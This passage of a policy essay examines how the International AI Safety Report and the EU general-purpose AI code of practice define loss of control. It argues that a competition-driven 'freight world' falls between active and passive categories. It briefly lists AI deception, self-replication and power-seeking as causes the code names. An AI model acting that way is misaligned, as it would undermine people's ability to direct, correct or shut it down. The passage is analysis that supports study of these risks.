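The reviews that governments are most likely to consult give less attention to the competition route. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divided loss of control into active and passive kinds, depending on whether AI systems undermine human control, and noted that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study". The 2026 edition keeps the distinction, but its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. A footnote defines passive scenarios as those in which people lose control by relying too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions, and refers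 to a section on human autonomy for a partial discussion.

That section is mostly about individuals, including their critical thinking, their trust in automated advice and their attachment to chatbots. It mentions that effects on individuals could accumulate until they changed society, but calls this "highly speculative" and says researchers lack ways to measure it. A different chapter discusses competition as a reason developers might spend too little on safety, and job losses have their own section. The 2026 report would therefore count the freight world as passive loss of control, but a reader would have to piece the case together from a footnote and three other parts of the report.

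The freight world doesn't perfectly fit even the "passive" kind of loss of control. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. In the freight world, each system still obeys its operator, but people have lost control over the combined result.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same difficulty. The passage quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) is concerned with people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a *model*. Most of the causes the code lists are kinds of misaligned or self-directed behaviour, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Even if a developer showed that customers can direct, modify and shut down every model it sells, competition could still leave those customers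 unable to manage without the models.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can have that effect. A definition based on this idea would cover the freight world without anyone having to show that a machine was in charge. It would also cover a war or an economic collapse that AI had set off, so anyone using it to estimate risk would still have to separate the causes and judge how likely each was.
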